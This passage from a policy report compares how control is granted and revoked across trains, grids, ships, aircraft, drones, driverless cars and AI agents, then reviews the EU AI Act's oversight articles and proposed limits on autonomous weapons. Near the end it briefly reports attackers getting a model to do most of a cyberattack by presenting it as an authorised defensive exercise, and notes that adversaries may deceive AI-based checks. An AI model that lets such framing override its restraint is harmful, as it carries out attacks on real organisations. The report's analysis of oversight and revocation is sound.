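| Trains | Signaller and radio block centre | Driver or driving computer | Track up to an end point, within speed limits | Timers on track sections and radio contact | Shortened authority or emergency stop | 84 seconds in the example from 160 km/h | Standstill | Interlocking and radio block centre |
| Power grids | Relay for a command, system operator for a clearance | Operator or program, maintenance crew | One breaker, one line | 20 seconds in sample settings, none for a clearance | Key at the breaker; only the crew's leader releases a clearance | Hours in Ukraine in 2015 | Breaker stays as it is, line stays dead | Relay, locks and tags |
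| Ships | Captain or master | Bridge station or remote centre | Steering or thrust | None | Override, or taking control at another station | About a minute on the BBC Africa | Defined in advance under the MASS Code | Steering control system |
| Space station | Flight directors in Houston and Moscow | US or Russian control system | Attitude of the whole station | None, but handovers follow a timetable | Ground commands or automatic transfer | Up to 70 minutes before an order could reach Nauka | Free drift, for a short time | Command software, which didn't cover Nauka |
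| Airliners | Air traffic controller | Pilots | Cleared route and altitude | None for a clearance | New clearance or TCAS advisory | 5 seconds allowed for pilots to react | Continued flight | Priority of advisories over the controller |
| Drones | Regulator, through service suppliers | Operator | Volumes of airspace | End time of each volume | Airspace closure, sent as a notice | No published figures | Landing, flying home or circling | Version check on flight plans |
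| Driverless cars | California DMV | Manufacturer | Road types, areas, hours and conditions | None for a deployment permit | Permit restriction or exclusion zone | 5 days for Waymo's freeways, about 5 minutes in the zone example | Stopped, out of traffic if possible | The car's own design |
| AI agents | User, through an authorisation server | Agent | Services and actions named in a token | One hour in the example | Revoked token or halt to model output | Up to 61 minutes for a token, 35 seconds for OpenAI's halt | Requests refused, perhaps with a task half done | Nothing in the token |

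Most of the time needed to revoke control of a train is spent braking. For Waymo's freeway service most of it was spent making the decision, for Nauka most of it was spent waiting for a ground station, and for an AI agent most of it can be spent waiting for the next check on its token. A legal time limit therefore achieves little if it covers the wrong stage. California's two-minute duty and OpenAI's 35-second limit both apply to the middle of the process, after somebody has decided to act and before the effects have ended. A limit on the whole process would be hard to set for cars because nobody controls the traffic around them, but regulators can at least require a timestamp for each stage.

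Exclusive control worked on the USS John S. McCain and among the space station systems that took part in it, but it prevented neither accident. An access token doesn't provide exclusive control, so two agents with valid tokens can edit the same invoice, and the later edit may erase the earlier one. The accounting service could prevent this by numbering each version of the invoice and rejecting any edit based on an old version, much as the discovery service does with drone flight plans.

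### Four candidate rules

Four rules look attractive as general requirements for any machine under delegated control. None of them fits all eight cases without exceptions.

| Case | Permission lapses without renewal | The machine enforces the limit | Both sides act in a handover | One priority rule settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | Fits | Fits, if the data are complete | Fits a change of driver, not an emergency stop | Fits: the safety computer's brakes win |
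| Power grids | Fits a reservation, not a clearance | Fits, with physical locks as well | Not when a worker turns the key to local | Fits, if it covers automatic commands |
| Ships | No | Only in part | Routine handovers only | Fits, with an emergency override |
| Space station | No, except into brief free drift | Fits, with an independent docking sensor | Routine handovers only | Only for systems that take part |
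| Airliners | No | Only in part | Only for the return to normal control | Fits, below stall and ground warnings |
| Drones | Fits the airspace, not the flight | Fits, if a landing place remains | Not with a frozen console | Fits |
| Driverless cars | Fits a permit, not an exclusion zone | Fits limits on a map or clock | Not for a firefighter at the car | Fits, but California has no such rule for overrides |
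| AI agents | Fits, with a way to undo unfinished work | Fits, in the service that receives the command | Not for revocation | Fits |

#### Lapse without renewal

Suppose a holder has gone silent, and the probability that it has really lost control is q. Stopping the machine costs S, whether or not the holder has failed. Letting it continue costs C if the holder has failed and nothing otherwise. Stopping is the better choice when

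S < q × C

A stopped train mostly causes delay. If a collision does 10,000 times as much harm as a delay, stopping is right even when only one silent train in 5,000 is out of control. Stopping an airliner at cruising height would make it crash, so the harm from stopping (S) is at least as large as the harm from letting an out-of-control aircraft continue (C). No realistic value of q, the probability that a silent aircraft is out of control, would justify stopping it.

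Rails support a train even when it stops, but an airliner must keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback state has to include flying. An absent controller's permission to fly it can lapse, but another controller's has to start at the same moment. Ships and the space station need the same arrangement, though they usually have more time. A small drone falls between the train and the airliner, since it can often land safely within a minute.

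A grid crew's clearance and a California exclusion zone are exceptions for a different reason, because their expiry would remove a protection. A better general rule is that the less dangerous condition should apply when nobody gives further instructions. Under this rule, a permission to act should usually expire, while a prohibition that protects people should continue until somebody confirms that they are safe.

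A permit for a whole fleet could have a softer form of expiry. The regulator could require new evidence by a fixed date and suspend the permit only if the company missed the deadline, so that a delay by the regulator wouldn't take cars off the road.

#### Enforcement by the machine

Onboard train computers, substation relays and the services that check agents' tokens already enforce limits themselves. A drone could do the same by storing the boundaries of closed airspace and staying outside them, as long as the closure left it somewhere to land.

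Equipment can enforce only what it can measure. It can usually measure position, speed, time and the size of a payment, but it can't reliably detect whether a road crew is at work ahead, as Waymo's cars showed. It also enforces an incomplete set of limits just as it would a complete one, as happened on the Cambrian Coast line. Regulators that require machine enforcement should therefore also require an independent check of the limits.

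On airliners and ships, a limit that is nearly always right could be fatal when it is wrong. A pilot following a TCAS advisory has to be able to break off for a stall warning, and a ship's master may need to leave an approved area to avoid a collision. The equipment should warn them and record what they do, but let them override the limit by a deliberate action. The case for giving an AI agent this freedom is much weaker. An agent preparing payments can nearly always wait for a person, and a late payment does far less harm than a stall.

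#### Action from both sides

Two-sided transfer works well for planned handovers, such as those between Houston and Moscow. It fails when the handover is needed because the current holder can't respond, as with a collapsed helmsman, a frozen drone console or a remote centre without power. If the transfer still requires the current holder's confirmation, control stays with a party that can't use it.

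Silence alone doesn't show whether the old holder is unconscious, busy or out of contact. A time limit allows a handover in all three cases, because the new station requests control and takes over if nobody refuses within 10 seconds. A ship at 20 knots covers about 100 metres in that time, which is acceptable in open water but may be too far in a crowded strait. The crew therefore still needs an immediate override, with a guard over the button and an alarm at the station that loses control.

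Revocation shouldn't depend on the holder's agreement. If an agent could keep its permission by withholding consent, the person who granted it would have no real way to take it back. A grid clearance does require the crew's consent, because a change of control could kill them, but a program doesn't face that risk.

#### One priority rule

Whether everyone follows the same rule can matter more than which rule they follow. At Überlingen, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. If both crews had followed the controller, or both had followed TCAS, the aircraft would probably have missed each other, because the controller had told only one of them to descend.

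The eight cases use at least four principles to settle conflicts:

- The nearest controller wins, as with the key at a breaker or the manual controls beside a ship's engine.
- The newest grant wins, as with fencing numbers.
- The earliest claim wins, as with a reserved breaker or drone plans of equal priority.
- The most restrictive command wins, as when a train's safety computer brakes against the driver.

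Giving priority to the most cautious command suits machines that can safely stand still. It doesn't resolve a conflict between "climb" and "descend", because neither is more cautious. Giving priority to the newest grant of control would have confirmed the mistaken transfer on the McCain, and giving it to the nearest controller would help an intruder who had reached the substation. So a law covering many kinds of machine shouldn't impose one of these principles on all of them. It could require a written order of priority for each function, known to everyone who may command it and covering both automatic and human commands. No priority rule would have helped the space station, because Nauka couldn't receive the command that had priority.

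### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the broadest existing law on keeping automated systems under human control. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, these include AI safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the means can vary with the risk. The AI system must halt, but the machine around it need not. In an aircraft, for example, a safe state could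 be one in which the software has given up control and a pilot is flying.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

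One provision of Article 26 comes close to granting limited, revocable authority. Police who use AI to identify a suspect from recorded biometric data, such as video, generally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. Each use may cover only what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. This safeguard is weakest when police search before they have authorisation, because they may learn a name before the authority refuses and will still know it after deleting the data.

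#### Gaps measured against the four rules

Neither article requires an operating permission to expire, limits how long a stop may take, governs a handover between two overseers or settles which of two conflicting commands prevails. A regulator could still argue that a system that took an hour to stop did not meet the requirement for effective oversight.

The Act comes closest to enforcement by the machine in recital 73, part of its explanatory preamble. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. This describes quite well how a train's safety computer constrains its driving computer. But a recital only guides the interpretation of the binding articles, and Article 14 lets the provider choose between measures built into the system and measures for its user to carry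 out.

Technical standards could fill these gaps. The Act presumes that a system built to an official European standard meets the corresponding requirements, so companies will probably follow such standards closely. A standard on oversight could require each provider to state its revocation time, what the system does if the overseer stops responding, and whose command takes priority. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

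#### Dates and coverage

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, partly because the standards were delayed. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I.

Some systems will remain exempt for longer, because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date may go on selling others of the same model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. This means manufacturers do not have to recertify old products, but it also gives them a reason to leave a design alone, even when changing it would be the best way to improve its stop function.

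Even in Europe, most of the vehicles in the comparison table fall outside Articles 14 and 26, which don't apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I. That section includes legislation on marine equipment, railways, motor vehicles and civil aviation, as the copy of the Act on Hugging Face shows. The EU is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for each of these industries. This is sensible, because a regulator that knows aircraft is less likely to require one to come to a standstill. But the oversight duties will apply to trains and aircraft only once the EU writes them into those rules.

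The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same section. By August 2028, machinery rules must reflect the Act's design requirements, including those of Article 14. The regulation doesn't require those rules to reflect Article 26. A robot's manufacturer would then have to build in a way to stop the robot, but the factory using it would have no duty under those rules to assign a trained person with the authority to stop it.

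The Annex III category for critical infrastructure includes electricity supply, so an AI safety component in a European grid control room should come under both articles in December 2027. The amended definition of a safety component may exclude a tool that only helps operators reduce costs, unless its failure would endanger people or property. The payment agent from the previous section probably isn't high-risk, because preparing supplier payments isn't a listed use.

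### Limits on autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so limits on autonomous weapons have to come from elsewhere. Once somebody activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. If rules limit where and for how long it may operate, its grant of authority has a scope and an expiry time.

The two limits work together because a weapon with less time to search can reach a smaller area. A weapon searching for targets at 30 metres per second could reach anything within 18 km in 10 minutes, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres. In one minute it could reach 1.8 km, or about 10 square kilometres. A commander has a fair chance of knowing who is in the smaller area and whether that will change within the minute.

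Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for limits on what autonomous weapons may target and on how long, where and at what scale they may operate. It wants people to supervise them, with enough time to intervene and switch them off. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. In August 2026, it published a working paper on the elements it considers critical for a binding agreement (ICRC, 2026).

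Governments have already accepted much of the idea in a weaker form. In 2023, the expert group under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in its report that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The group then worked on a draft text for a possible agreement. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) previewed the November 2026 meeting in Geneva where governments were to discuss the draft as the basis for a future instrument.

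The UN talks on killer robots ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the agreement contained no commitment to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them.

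#### The case against binding limits

States that resist binding limits have a serious argument about enforcement. A limit on duration can be a software setting, which an inspector can't see from outside and an army can change quickly, so a state that kept to the limit might face one that didn't. Some defensive systems also have to stay active for months, because an incoming missile leaves no time to renew a permission. The US and Russia have argued in earlier talks that the existing law of war covers these weapons.

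The US can also point to a Defense Department directive that requires designs to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and to a similar commitment it made in a 2023 political declaration. But Burak Oktenli argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that this policy sets a requirement "without supplying a mechanism". If a weapon completes an action before anybody can review it, the commander is responsible for a decision that no human made.

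The same convention already has a binding expiry rule for one type of weapon. Its amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996, sets the rule for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Of every 1,000 activated mines, no more than 100 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one may still work after 120 days. The US, Russia and Israel all accepted the protocol, so major military powers can agree to make a weapon stop working after a set time. But a mine's timer is easier to verify than an autonomous weapon's expiry, because testers can take a sample of mines and wait. For an autonomous weapon, they would have to inspect the software and then make sure nobody replaced it.

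Defensive systems are a stronger argument for an exception to a short time limit than for having no limits. A ship's missile defence can run for months while firing only at fast incoming objects within a fixed distance of the ship. A negotiated rule could let states run a system for longer if they restrict it to a smaller area or a narrower set of targets.

### Holders that nobody can fully predict

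The main objection to applying any of this to AI is that engineered limits are designed for a predictable holder of control and a fixed set of actions. A driving computer can make a train go faster or slower, and a relay can open or close a breaker, so engineers can list the dangerous combinations and block them. Predictability is also a basic condition in the debate on autonomous weapons, where Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports a consensus that such a weapon must be "predictable, reliable and transparent".

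An AI agent may write a new program or find a use for a tool that nobody had considered. Even a fixed list of commands leaves a great deal open. With 20 permitted commands and a task of 10 steps, the number of possible sequences is

20¹⁰ ≈ 10 trillion

Engineers can thoroughly test 20 commands, but not 10 trillion sequences of them. Oktenli makes the same point about weapons and cyber tools, where steps that may look harmless individually, such as moving to one place or scanning another, can cause damage in sequence. He adds that an adversary can get a model to abandon its own restraint. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, the attackers presented the operation to a model as an authorised defensive exercise and got it to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations.

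Oktenli's reply is to enforce permission outside the model, at the point where the action takes effect. The train's safety computer already works this way. It only has to compare position and speed with the authority, without predicting what the driving computer will do. Calvert describes a similar policy for weapons, "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to an operational box. The limits can be strict even if nobody understands how the system works internally.

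Outside enforcement can also stop some harmful sequences of actions if the limits apply to totals. An agent that may prepare drafts of up to €1,000 each, one every two seconds, could prepare €1.8 million worth in an hour with every draft within its limit. A daily limit of €10,000 would stop it after the tenth full-sized draft, regardless of the agent's intent. Limits on the number of breakers opened or records copied work the same way.

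The objection still holds for limits that depend on meaning. An outside check can't establish by counting that a supplier's invoice is fraudulent or that a group of people is trying to surrender. If the check relies on a second AI model, an adversary may be able to deceive both models. If it uses the same sensors as the weapon, it will miss what they miss. On the Cambrian Coast line, the signallers' screen similarly shared a fault with the software that loaded the speed restrictions. Oktenli would prevent the model's inputs from affecting the check and require a person to authorise any strike that risks irreversible harm. The approval adds little unless that person also has information from a separate source.

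The reply is therefore strong where a limit concerns place, time, quantity or access and every route to the action passes through the check, but weak where an action stays within all those limits and is still wrong. The objection is a good reason to distrust instructions and built-in restraint as the only safeguard, and to set tight limits for holders whose behaviour is hard to predict, but it does not justify doing without limits.

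Oktenli also wants high-stakes actions to wait for authorisation and to abort if none arrives in time. This suits military strikes and payments, which can usually be carried out later. But in a collision-avoidance system, the same default would withhold the command to climb until it was too late to prevent a collision.
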